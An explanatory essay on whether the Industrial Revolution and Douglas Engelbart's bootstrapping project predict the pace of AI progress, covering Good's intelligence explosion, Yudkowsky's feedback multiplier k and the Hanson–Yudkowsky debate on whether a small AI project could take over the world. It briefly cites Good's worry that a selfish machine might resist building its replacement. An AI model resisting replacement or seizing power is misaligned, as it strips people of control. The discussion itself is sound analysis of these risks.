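# Historical analogies for AI progress: the Industrial Revolution, the Engelbart project and the dispute over what they show

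## What is being compared, and what the comparisons are meant to predict

People forecast how fast artificial intelligence will advance, and how much it will change the economy, by comparing it with earlier technologies or earlier attempts to speed up invention. Most of these comparisons are with the Industrial Revolution or with steam, electricity and the computer, the three technologies that economists usually compare with AI. A smaller literature uses the work of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who from the 1960s led a team that built computer tools and used them to build better ones.

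On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a short statement saying that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia on leave at the AI company Anthropic, helped to organise it. "Steam, electricity, and computers each gave societies decades to adapt," he said in the press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). He argued that AI might allow only a few years, so governments that wait for certainty will act too late. Korinek uses the older technologies to show how long adaptation used to take, then argues that AI may leave less time. He needs other evidence for that claim, since none of the three earlier changes was fast.

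The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* summarises a podcast interview with Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. He described artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches the human mind across the board) as having ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, over a decade rather than a century. The first "ten times" is hard to check because impact has no unit, but the second is a claim about dates. Hassabis, too, draws a conclusion about policy. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), in July 2026 he proposed a US-led standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

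The steam engine can also be used to support the opposite conclusion. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, responded to the July statement in a post on X, which appears in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). He wrote that he was glad no self-appointed policymaker had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. Cochrane and Korinek could agree on everything that happened in the age of steam, because Korinek's inference depends on AI differing from steam in speed, while Cochrane's depends on early steering going as badly for AI as it would have for steam.

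The Industrial Revolution was the change from hand production to machines, factories and steam power that began in Britain and ran from about 1760 to 1840. In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, Clancy (2026) puts growth in British output per person at around 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652, and at around 1.02% by 1850, where it stayed until 1913. Output per person takes about a thousand years to double at the earlier rate and about 68 years at the later one.

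### Good's argument

People who expect AI to advance faster than older technologies often have in mind recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. Steam engines helped supply their own fuel by pumping water out of coal mines, but people had to design each better engine.

The argument goes back to Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers usually date it to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest humans at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design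 better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again.

Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and some later quotations of the passage stop just before this condition. flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* quotes the full sentence and reproduces Good's note on the drafting, which began with talks in 1962 and 1963 and ended with a revised text in May 1964. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, a forecast included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. The century ended without such a machine, which counts against his timing but is little evidence about the mechanism, because the mechanism starts only once the machine exists.

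An earlier piece, Good (1962), considered the problem that a selfish machine might not want to design the better machine that would replace it. Good proposed letting the machine improve itself, for example by growing larger. He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he was assuming that each improved machine could in turn design one that was better by a comparable amount. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that, within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Good's definition doesn't guarantee this, because design might get harder faster than the designers get better.

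In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, treats the premise as an open problem about returns on investment. He states it using k, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron brings about by splitting atoms. For AI, k is a feedback multiplier, the further improvement that one unit of improvement causes. If k is 0.5, one unit leads to another half, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. If k is 0.9, the total is ten units, but the chain still dies out. If k is 1 or more, the chain sustains itself.

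Yudkowsky sketches what the world would look like on either side of that line.

If k is below 1, self-improvement "fizzles". Many problems in computer science demand exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance. On that assumption, an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gains only log(w), and if it reinvests that gain, it gets log(w + log(w)). If w is a million, the initial gain is about 13.8 (using natural logarithms), and reinvestment raises it by about 0.00001. The AI improves itself, as Good said it would, but then makes almost no further progress.

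With k slightly above 1, AI behaves as the world economy has for many decades. People make discoveries, reinvest the proceeds and get roughly exponential growth. As AI systems take over more of the mental work, the growth rate gradually rises.

An explosion needs k well above 1. Yudkowsky thinks this is possible because an AI could use its gains to give itself faster processors, more hardware and better algorithms. Humans made large gains from agriculture, science and computers, but could never use them to speed up their own neurons. If he is right, economic history only shows growth without the most important feedback loop.

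The delay in the loop matters as much as the multiplier. The first human-made critical pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago on December 2, 1942, had a multiplier, k, of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. An AI that improves by rewriting its own software has a much shorter delay in its loop than one that can improve only after someone builds a new chip factory.

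### Three questions that people put to history

The analogies get asked about three things, and a good deal of the quarrel over them comes from running the three together.

One question is whether progress will accelerate, with each round of improvement making the next larger or quicker. The economist Robin Hanson describes two opposing forces in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, but a larger economy can explore more ideas at once, which speeds growth up. A historical case shows which force was stronger on one occasion.

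Another question is whether the gains will stay inside one project. A single laboratory might use its improvements in its own work and leave the rest of the world behind (a local takeoff), or the improvements might spread through leaks and sales so that everyone advances together. In Yudkowsky's gradual scenario, no single AI matters much next to an economy of more than seven billion people, and AI progress depends for a long time on contributions from the whole world. He attributes this view roughly to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. In the explosive scenario, the first system to get sustained returns from improving itself pulls away from everything else. Good's preference for a single machine under the United Nations shows how early the issue arose, though it concerned control and was not a forecast that one project would win.

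The remaining question is how soon any of this changes output, wages and what firms do. That depends on more than the speed of invention, because people have to adopt a technology and rearrange their work around it. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) recounts the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam added noticeably to British productivity only after 1830, because the industries that first used it made up a small fraction of the economy. James Watt's improved engine was more than half a century old by then.

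Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Yudkowsky distinguishes the thesis of an intelligence explosion from that of a general economic speed-up, using a 1998 model of Hanson's. Hanson supposed that computers could run emulations of human brains, so that anyone who bought a computer had in effect bought a skilled worker. In the model, the world economy doubles within months, although no mind is smarter than a human one and no project pulls far ahead of the others. Conversely, one laboratory's AI could improve very rapidly for two years while hospitals, courts and building sites carried on much as before. Evidence that steam took decades to raise productivity therefore does not rule out AI research speeding itself up. Even if AI research can do so, that alone is little help in predicting next year's economic output.

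Engelbart's project bears mainly on acceleration and on whether gains stay local. A single team applied its own tools to its own work, a strategy Engelbart called bootstrapping, so one can ask whether each generation of tools made the next come sooner and whether the team drew ahead of everyone else. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over this case in blog posts later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The case is much less informative about the timing of economic effects, because a single laboratory is too small to show up in national output.

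Steam and electricity, by contrast, are useful evidence on timing, because thousands of firms adopted them over long periods and economic historians can follow the results in productivity figures. Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning that they have many uses across the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. But people did the inventing throughout, so both are poor evidence on recursive self-improvement.

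The Industrial Revolution as a whole is harder to classify. The slow spread of machinery is evidence about timing, but growth in output per person also rose about fifteenfold between Clancy's two periods, which concerns acceleration. Hassabis's formula uses both. Clancy thinks that people who expect another jump of that size rely too heavily on the precedent.

### Reference classes, outside views and inside views

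An ordinary problem of prediction underlies these disputes. Suppose a couple want to know how long their kitchen renovation will take. They can list the jobs and add up the times: a week to strip out the old units, a week for pipes and wiring, two weeks for plaster and flooring, and a week to fit the cabinets, or five weeks in total. This is an inside view, a prediction based on a model of the causes at work in the particular case.

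The couple can instead ask ten neighbours who have renovated kitchens, learn that the typical job took eleven weeks, and predict the same for their own. This is an outside view, a prediction based on past cases and made without considering how the new case works. The ten kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases they group their own with.

The outside view allows for problems missing from the couple's list, such as a late delivery or a plumber who fails to turn up, because the neighbours' eleven weeks already include them. Its weakness is that the forecast depends on which neighbours are chosen. Perhaps six of the ten knocked down a wall, which the couple do not intend to do, and the other four finished in seven weeks. The couple cannot tell from the ten durations alone whether to forecast eleven weeks or seven. They have to think about causes again, because they need some idea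 of why kitchens take as long as they do.

AI forecasters have few past cases to compare AI with. If AI belongs with steam, electricity and computers, the outside view, which forecasts from the record of similar cases, gives a timescale of decades. Korinek accepts that record but denies that AI will follow it, so he needs an inside view, an account of what makes AI faster. Yudkowsky would mostly set aside analogies with supposedly similar past events and work out the underlying returns on investment instead. He illustrates why with the Chicago pile, though he says he does not mean it as an analogy for AI. Fermi's team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and then flattened. An observer with only that record would have expected it to flatten again. Fermi, who understood the physics, ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced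 that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

Fermi had a tested theory of neutrons and uranium, though, and could calculate almost exactly which layer of bricks would make the pile go critical. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands cognitive algorithms nearly as well, or knows how hard it is to improve an AI by adding resources or reworking its methods. He hopes only for coarser answers, such as whether adding more will eventually raise k above 1.

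## Engelbart's plan to improve the tools that improve tools, and its outcome

Engelbart also hoped for a chain reaction, in his case involving people and their tools. The idea came to him in 1951, when he was an electrical engineer at a government aeronautics laboratory in Mountain View, California. He had concluded that humanity's problems were getting harder faster than people were getting better at handling them. He had serviced radar consoles during the war, and he pictured himself working at a similar screen, with colleagues at other screens on the same computer. He told this story in a retrospective from the mid-1980s, which comes after *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*.

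In 1957 Engelbart joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, and a small Air Force grant later gave him time to develop his idea. He looked for allies in existing fields, including AI, but the people he met restated his plan in their own terms and left out most of it. One specialist in information retrieval grew angry when Engelbart would not agree that his whole plan was information retrieval. Engelbart decided he needed a framework of his own.

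### A person, a pencil and a brick

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) set out to raise people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He wanted to improve a system made up of a person and four kinds of help: artifacts, language, methodology and training. Artifacts are physical objects for handling materials or symbols. Language covers both the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols for them. Methodology is the set of procedures by which people organise their work, and training is the practice that makes the other three usable. Someone from a society without cars has the same senses and muscles as a commuter but cannot drive through traffic, because the rest of the system is missing.

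Engelbart thought that intelligence seldom limited what people achieved, and that any one improvement in the system would trigger others. He saw no reason to expect smaller gains than those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats. As an example, he described an architect using a screen three feet across to design a building on a steep hillside. The computer works out that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

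Engelbart also suspected that the tools people use to write and rearrange symbols affect their language and thinking. This was hard to test with a better tool, since none existed yet, so he made an existing one worse by fastening a pencil to a brick. Writing with it was slower and less precise, the letters had to be larger when he hurried, and copying a passage twice tired his hand and arm. If all pencils had been like that, he argued, commerce and government would have kept different records, and fewer people would have written out long, careful arguments.

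The brick is good evidence that a bad tool holds people back, but it doesn't show that a better one would help them as much. Suppose an essay takes ten hours, one of which is spent moving the pencil. If a brick makes that part ten times slower, the essay takes 19 hours, but a machine that makes it instantaneous only cuts the total to nine. Engelbart also expected people to adopt new methods once they could rearrange their notes and arguments at will, and the brick cannot show how much those methods would help.

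### Why he started with programmers

Engelbart recommended improving computer programming first. He gave nine reasons, among them that programmers could work alone on large, realistic problems. Programs have an unambiguous form, so a computer could process them easily, and it was fairly simple to check whether a program worked. Programmers were also used to computers, so the new equipment would seem less strange to them. His last reason was that the research itself would need a lot of programming, so anything that made programmers better would also speed up the research.

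He called this a regenerative feature, and later bootstrapping. The researchers were, in his words, "developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong." He proposed that a group of four to six people work on improving their own programming, focusing on the kind their research required. In a second phase, one group would continue making tools for the researchers, and another would turn the results into systems for outside users.

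Engelbart had previously favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects, but by 1962 he preferred quick, rough improvements that the team could use at once. He expected the gains to be obvious without careful measurement. If they weren't after a year or so, it would be time for a more scientific approach. This was a reasonable way to start, but it meant that nobody planned to collect the figures that would later show how strong the feedback was.

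### Three levels of improvement

Thirty years later, in *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (1992), Engelbart put the strategy in a form any organisation could use. He divided an organisation's work into A, its ordinary work; B, the work of improving A; and C, the work of improving B.

At a firm that designs water pumps, for example, A is designing the pumps. B is the work of a small group that finds and fixes whatever slows the engineers down, such as old drawings that can't be searched. C is improving how that group works. If the group spends weeks on interviews before each fix, C could be setting up a log in which engineers note delays as they happen, so that the group can find the next problem sooner.

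Now suppose that every month the group's fixes add two drawings to the firm's monthly output. After two years the engineers finish 148 a month. If C also raises that monthly gain by a tenth of a drawing each month, they finish about 176. After four years the two figures are 196 and about 309. Engelbart described this difference in terms of calculus, saying that money spent on B raises the first derivative of the improvement curve (its slope) and money spent on C raises the second derivative (how fast the slope increases).

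The pump example is generous in assuming that fixes never get harder to find, but it leaves out the feedback that gave bootstrapping its name. The searchable files and the log might also help the people doing B and C with their own work. Engelbart looked for improvements that would help at every level, and settled on the tools and habits people use to record, find and combine knowledge. Once gains feed back, the outcome depends on how much further improvement each one leads to, which is Yudkowsky's multiplier k. Engelbart's scheme is a guide to where to invest, but it does not include a value for k.

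Engelbart's plan also allowed organisations to share the gains. A firm's A and B work may be secret, but C work is much the same everywhere, so the Doug Engelbart Institute's *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ* recommends that organisations pool their C work and share the cost of early trials.

### What the laboratory built

Engelbart had trouble finding money. In 1961 one agency turned him down partly because it thought he would struggle to hire programmers in the Palo Alto area, far from the centres of computer expertise. He had a funded project by early 1963, after J. C. R. Licklider took over computing research at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department. Licklider had publicly committed himself to close cooperation between people and computers. The first year went badly because Licklider wanted Engelbart to use a distant computer in Santa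 Monica, but an unexpected offer from Bob Taylor at NASA saved the programme. The Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, in New York State, also contributed. By the end of the decade the funding was substantial. *Study for the Development of Computer Augmented Management Techniques* (Engelbart, English and Evans, 1969) lists a single ARPA-sponsored contract worth $1,515,222 over two years.

The main product was a program called NLS, for "online system". *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes a version with twelve screens sharing one computer, ten of them normally in the researchers' offices. Each workstation had a keyboard, a mouse and a five-key handset for entering letters and commands by pressing keys in combination. NLS stored every document as a numbered outline. A user could hide everything below a chosen level, show only the first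 line of each entry, filter entries by their content, or follow a link to another passage.

The team came closest to tools that make tools in its programming languages. A programmer described, in an ordinary NLS document, what each command should do and how the computer should respond to each keystroke. A translator program turned this description into a new working version of the NLS control program. The translator itself came from another program that generated translators. To change a command, a programmer could edit the description in NLS, run the translator and debug the result, all from the same screen.

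In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the system at a computer conference in San Francisco. He sat on stage at a console linked to the laboratory in Menlo Park, about 30 miles away, with his display projected onto a 20-foot screen. Two microwave links carried pictures from the laboratory, so the audience could see a colleague's face next to the text that he and Engelbart were both working on. The demonstration involved about 17 people and lasted 90 minutes. Irby, who was in the audience, was "completely blown away" and talked his way into a job the following week. He credits the group with the mouse, multiple windows and integrated text and graphics, among other things, though the team began designing windows only after the demonstration.

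The researchers were also the experimental subjects, an arrangement that Engelbart and English called "recursive". They wanted to do all their work at the screens, including scratch notes. They had already used their computer aids to produce *Study for the Development of Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (1967). According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, the programmers wrote and compiled code in NLS and used it to track bugs and versions, while the whole team used it for plans, memos and proposals. Around 1970 they added electronic mail and a permanent archive called the Journal, which grew to more than 100,000 items.

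### Did the team get faster?

The laboratory compared its pointing devices by timing people as they selected text on a screen, with an allowance for correcting errors. People did better with the mouse than with the light pen or the joystick. Engelbart and English also found that about five hours of practice was generally enough to make the handset worth using. These tests covered only pointing and typing, which are a small part of designing software.

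The best testimony about the team's own work concerns the move of NLS to a new computer, the PDP-10. The programmers wrote the new code in the old NLS, sent it over the ARPANET (the early computer network that ARPA funded) to a PDP-10 at the University of Utah, and debugged it there without leaving their desks. In the retrospective that Irby introduced, Engelbart recalled that they finished in a remarkably short time, which he credited partly to the network and partly to NLS. He didn't say how long the move took or how long he would have expected it to take with other tools.

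The Doug Engelbart Institute, which exists to promote his ideas, goes further and attributes much of the laboratory's inventiveness to everyone there working in the new way. It doesn't compare his team with a similarly talented one that used ordinary tools. A formal evaluation followed, *Evaluation and Analysis of an Augmented Knowledge Workshop* (1974), whose first phase ended in 1973 at the Rome Air Development Center. It was a psychometric study of how the system affected its users' behaviour in an applied setting. Even a very favourable result would be evidence about customers, not about whether the toolmakers were making tools faster.

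The laboratory's dates also don't show whether its tools sped up later work. The 1968 system followed five years of work on three earlier computers. The PDP-10 version was in place by 1971, and the full design, in which one user interface could serve many programs across a network, was working by 1976. Each version did more than the one before, so the intervals between them are hard to compare. The staff also grew from about 18 in 1969 to about 45 in 1976, so an increase in output could have come from the extra people. The record shows that the group was productive and used its own inventions every day, but it contains no estimate of how much each invention sped up the next.

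### How the project came apart

After the demonstration, Engelbart thought that everyone would start "augmenting", but few did. NASA's support ended by 1969, which left ARPA and Rome as sponsors. He had volunteered to run the ARPANET's information centre, hoping that its users would become a community that improved its own ways of working, but the network grew so fast that the centre had to cut back its services. The laboratory also began to supply NLS to Defense Department offices as a paid service over the network. To share its customers' conditions, the team switched to the slower remote service they used. This made its own tools worse, because it lost its fast local displays and, with them, its integrated graphics.

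From 1974, more and more of the money was for applications and for goals that other organisations had set. In the retrospective, Engelbart says that his own research "virtually stopped" at that point, even though the headcount kept rising for another two years. During the 1970s, Bill English, the engineer who had made the 1968 demonstration work, left for Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto (PARC), as did Irby and three other leading members of the team. At PARC they built a personal workstation that used many of the same ideas.

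In 1977 SRI transferred the business to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare renamed the system AUGMENT and sold it as office automation. Engelbart moved to Tymshare too, and compared selling the system to taking a bulldozer to help people in their back yards. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas acquired Tymshare, including AUGMENT, in 1984.

### Rival explanations

The sponsors' change of priorities is the explanation that best fits the dates, since the research stalled when its funding went elsewhere. But an agency might have kept funding the original plan if it had seen clear proof that bootstrapping worked, and the laboratory had chosen not to spend its early years collecting that proof.

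Many people blame the project's outcome on how hard its tools were to learn. Engelbart and English reported that readers disliked the numbered outlines at first, though they said that people nearly always came to prefer them. Engelbart never accepted ease of learning as the right goal, though he conceded that buyers wanted easy products. He said that a tricycle is easy to learn, but a few hours of wobbling on a bicycle gives the rider far more mobility, and that his six-year-old children had learned the handset's code in under a week. The difficulty helps explain why so few outsiders adopted the system, but it explains less about why people left for PARC, because those who left were among its most expert users.

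Those outsiders also changed what the laboratory did. Thierry Bardini, a communication scholar at the Université de Montréal, called one chapter of his history of the project "The Arrival of the Real User and the Beginning of the End", according to Siencnik's notes on the book. A researcher who has joined an experiment will put up with a tool that changes every week, but a defence office with reports to finish wants it to keep working. Serving such offices also takes people away from research.

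Cheap personal computers are a weaker explanation. They can hardly account for the end of the laboratory, because the first mass-market models went on sale in 1977, three years after the research money had shifted. They can account for some of AUGMENT's poor sales, since they suited people working alone, while NLS was for groups sharing files on a central machine. Some NLS features were also very expensive. In the mid-1970s, a customer who wanted graphics needed a terminal costing $10,000 to $15,000.

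Management was another problem. SRI was used to small groups that formed around a contract and then broke up, and it had no good way to run a group that wanted to pursue a single plan for decades. Engelbart also caused trouble by insisting that every message sent through the Journal stay there permanently. One colleague could never bring himself to enter a memo, and another, whom Engelbart valued highly, objected so strongly that the rule may have hastened his departure. In the retrospective that Irby introduced, Engelbart admits that he never understood what he calls the "great collapse". He suspected that SRI, the sponsors, the customers and his own staff had all wanted different things, but he didn't think he could blame a market for not being ready, so he was left with only himself to blame, as the person in charge.

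In *Bootstrapping*, a review of Bardini's history, Bernstein (2024) praises Bardini for trying to explain the project's collapse as well as its successes, but is uneasy that much of the evidence comes from a novel about real people under invented names. The group's electronic records support that evidence, which is some reassurance, but a novel is still a shaky basis for deciding who was to blame.

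Bardini's book also describes a different kind of failure. Engelbart had wanted tools and people's ways of working to change together, each prompting changes in the other, a process he called co-evolution. As GUIdebook's *Bootstrapping* summarises the argument, later developers replaced this with a less demanding idea, in which technology would progress and people would adapt to products that were supposed to be easy to use. Engelbart similarly complained that technology had been driving the whole process while hardly anyone worked on methods, skills and organisation. This explains how the mouse could spread around the world without the plan behind it, though it does little to explain why the sponsors began directing their money towards other goals in 1974.

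Engelbart's later writings suggest that he thought most of the plan was still undone. In 1992 he wrote that people had "barely learned to harness" digital technology, and that they still didn't see how large the possible gains were or that a practical strategy existed for pursuing them. In *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, a talk at IBM, Engelbart (2003) acknowledged the enormous growth in computing over the previous fifty years but argued that the people financing innovation were short-sighted and focused on the wrong things. He was still asking for someone to invest in the ability to improve.

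## Hanson and Yudkowsky on what Engelbart's project shows

Some people feared that a small team with an AI, or the AI alone, would improve itself so fast that it could take over the world. In November 2008, Robin Hanson argued that the outcome of Engelbart's project was a reason to doubt this, because he thought Engelbart had already tried something similar with people and computers. He made the argument on a blog he then shared with Yudkowsky, who replied there over the following weeks. In the book of their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky call this kind of very rapid rise "foom".

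### A company called UberTool

Hanson began with tools in general, saying that one kind of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. This aid can run in a circle. For example, a lathe cuts the screws for a better milling machine, which then shapes the parts for a better lathe. If the circle is short and the aid is strong, the tools can improve together in a rapid burst, which he called a storm. Most storms soon die down, but by Hanson's count, no more than three in human history were big and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

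Hanson then asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists. A firm called UberTool has found a set of tools that improve one another, and plans to spend millions on improving them rapidly. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will continue in private until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Gains that large might justify the investment even if the chance of success were tiny, but Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even that much chance.

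Yudkowsky answered that the firm would need an invention on the scale of animal brains or human brains, and that one on the scale of farming would not be enough. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because he wouldn't expect people who really believed in such a plan to talk that way.

### Engelbart as the closest real case

The next day Hanson named Engelbart as the person he knew who had come closest to carrying out an UberTool plan. Two days after that he drew his conclusion. The argument goes roughly like this:

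1. The computer was the most powerful invention of its century, and computer tools are unusually good at improving one another.
2. Engelbart understood this by 1962, in far more detail than almost anyone else, and then led a skilled team that worked on it for years.
3. If a small team could leave the world behind by improving its own tools, Engelbart's should have had a decent chance.
4. His team came nowhere near displacing anyone, and its tools did not seem to make it radically productive, even at improving those tools.
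5. Anyone who expects a small AI project to take over therefore has to explain what it would have that Engelbart's team lacked.

Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools. The big insight behind a word processor, for example, is that people can edit text on a screen before they print it. But a good word processor also has to undo mistakes, recover a file after a crash and stop a heading from landing alone at the foot of a page. People mostly discover such needs by using the software. Hanson did not think that Engelbart had missed some key idea, and he doubted that traveling through time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped him much.

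Hanson accepted that small teams had sometimes gained great power suddenly, but he couldn't recall one that had done so by rapidly improving its own tools. He ended by asking about the AI scenario, "what makes that scenario reasonable if the UberTool scenario is not?"

In his next post Hanson listed conditions that determine how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead. The gap tends to be wide when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrow when rivals can copy one another, share standards or supply one another's parts. He thought that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. Engelbart's laboratory leaked a great deal of information when English, Irby and three other leading members took their knowledge to Xerox.

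### Why Yudkowsky thought an AI would be different

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world. He attributed this to what he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work or changes how it is built, and he believed it also explained why human brains had taken over. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would gain more from past successes than human tool teams do.

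Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with an optimising compiler. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the program faster. If a programmer runs such a compiler on its own code, the result is a faster compiler that makes the same improvements as before to any program it receives. Running the new compiler on its own code produces the same output, only sooner, so the compiler gets no faster after the first round.

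Yudkowsky himself pointed out an exception. A compiler might have so many possible improvements to search through that it normally runs out of time. A faster version would then get further and find some that the original missed. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster and assume, for simplicity, that extra speed yields extra improvements in proportion. The second pass then brings the total speedup to 24%, the third to 24.8%, and later passes bring it closer to 25% but never beyond. Each gain is a fifth as large as the one before, so the feedback multiplier k is 0.2.

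### The arithmetic of k

The same sum works for any k below 1. Let the first improvement count as one unit. It causes k units of further improvement, which cause k × k more, and so on, so the total is

T = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying each term by k gives the same series without the first term, 1, so kT = T − 1. Rearranging gives T = 1/(1 − k).

At k = 0.1 the total is 1/0.9, or about 1.11 units, so feedback adds only a ninth to the original improvement. The total is 2 units at k = 0.5 and 10 units at k = 0.9. The table gives the running total after 10 and 50 rounds of feedback, including the first unit.

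| k | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.86 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 51 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | 1,281 | no limit |

Below 1 each round adds less than the last, and the total settles. At exactly 1, every round adds another full unit, so the total keeps rising in a straight line. Above 1 each round adds more than the last, and the growth is exponential. The formula no longer applies from 1 upwards, because the series has no finite sum. (At 1.1 it would give −10, which is meaningless.)

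The total is also far more sensitive to k when k is close to 1. Raising k from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the total from 1.11 to 1.25, which a team might not notice, but raising k from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20.

All of this treats k as a constant. That is a good approximation for a pile of uranium, since one splitting atom is much like another. Yudkowsky warned that software improvements differ from one another, because nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly. He suggested using k as a rough average that ignores these differences. If the easy improvements come first, k falls as the work goes on, and a project can start with k above 1 and still stop.

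### Eurisko

The compiler can change only how quickly it works, not what it does. Yudkowsky therefore turned to Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s and that he thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. Eurisko worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some suggested designs and others suggested new heuristics. Those of the second kind could be applied to any heuristic, including themselves. For example, Eurisko went from "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes".

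Lenat used Eurisko to design computer circuits and also fleets for Traveller, a war game set in space. Eurisko became the Traveller champion without having played a human before. Lenat helped it by pruning its heuristics, but it eventually ran out of useful changes to make to itself, and he couldn't get it to improve further.

Yudkowsky called Eurisko more recursive than human beings, but its k still stayed below 1, which is a problem for the view that an AI only needs access to its own workings. He attributed this to a lack of insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Eurisko either changed its rules blindly or followed simple procedures for changing them, so it searched slowly.

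Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own theory of what went wrong with Eurisko, which Hanson found quite plausible. Lenat had moved on to Cyc, a project to give a computer a huge stock of everyday knowledge, mostly entered by hand. If a machine needs that much knowledge before it can improve itself, Eurisko's problem looks a lot like Engelbart's as Hanson describes it, because both needed thousands of small things that one clever design could not supply. Yudkowsky answered with a list of his earlier essays. One program's failure is too little evidence to decide between the two explanations.

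### The work that better tools didn't reach

Yudkowsky returned to Engelbart on November 26, after reading the first parts of the 1962 report. He thought Engelbart had made what he called the classic mistake of AI, which is to notice the words and symbols people think with but not the brain processes that do most of the thinking. People can choose whether to say the word "apple". They can also picture an apple upside down, but they have no idea how they do it, and they knew about apples long before they knew that the visual cortex existed.

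Engelbart was right to be enthusiastic about cutting and pasting text on a screen. But Yudkowsky considered what would follow if Engelbart had overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the intellectual work of writing goes into fighting the typewriter. A machine that Engelbart expected to make writers 20% more productive would then make them only 2% more productive, because they would still have to come up with good sentences and good arguments. Inventing new tools depends even more on such hidden work. A team might therefore produce documents noticeably faster but be hardly any better at designing its next system, leaving k far below 1.

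Yudkowsky also argued that software could not give its users Engelbart's own abilities. He cited the menu for shutting down Windows Vista, a couple of hundred lines of code that took more than a year and involved 43 people at Microsoft. They all had far better computers than Engelbart's, but the menu was still unimpressive.

Yudkowsky admitted that he was "reading heavily between the lines" of a single paper. The hidden-labour argument fits Engelbart's word processor well, but it fits his decision to start with programmers less well, because he chose them partly so that better programming would speed up the research itself. His laboratory's translator programs also took over part of the job of making the next tool, although somebody still had to think of the commands first.

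### A team that makes 1% of its own progress

Yudkowsky also argued that Engelbart's loop was too small, because most of the progress his team relied on came from outside. For example, a laboratory's equipment and methods might improve by 100 points in a year, with 99 coming from chip makers, universities and other firms and one from the laboratory's own work. If new tools made its staff 50% more productive, that one point would become 1.5 and the total would become 100.5, speeding up the laboratory's progress by half of one percent. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile in which only 1% of the uranium could take part in the chain reaction.

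This distinguishes the k of the whole world from the k of one team. Suppose that every improvement in computing caused two more somewhere in the field, so that the field had a k of 2 and grew explosively. If only 1% of those effects came back to one team, its own k would be 0.02. The team would advance very rapidly, but so would everyone else, and it would gain very little by keeping its inventions secret. To sustain a chain reaction alone, it would need either a far larger share of the work or a k of 100 in the field as a whole.

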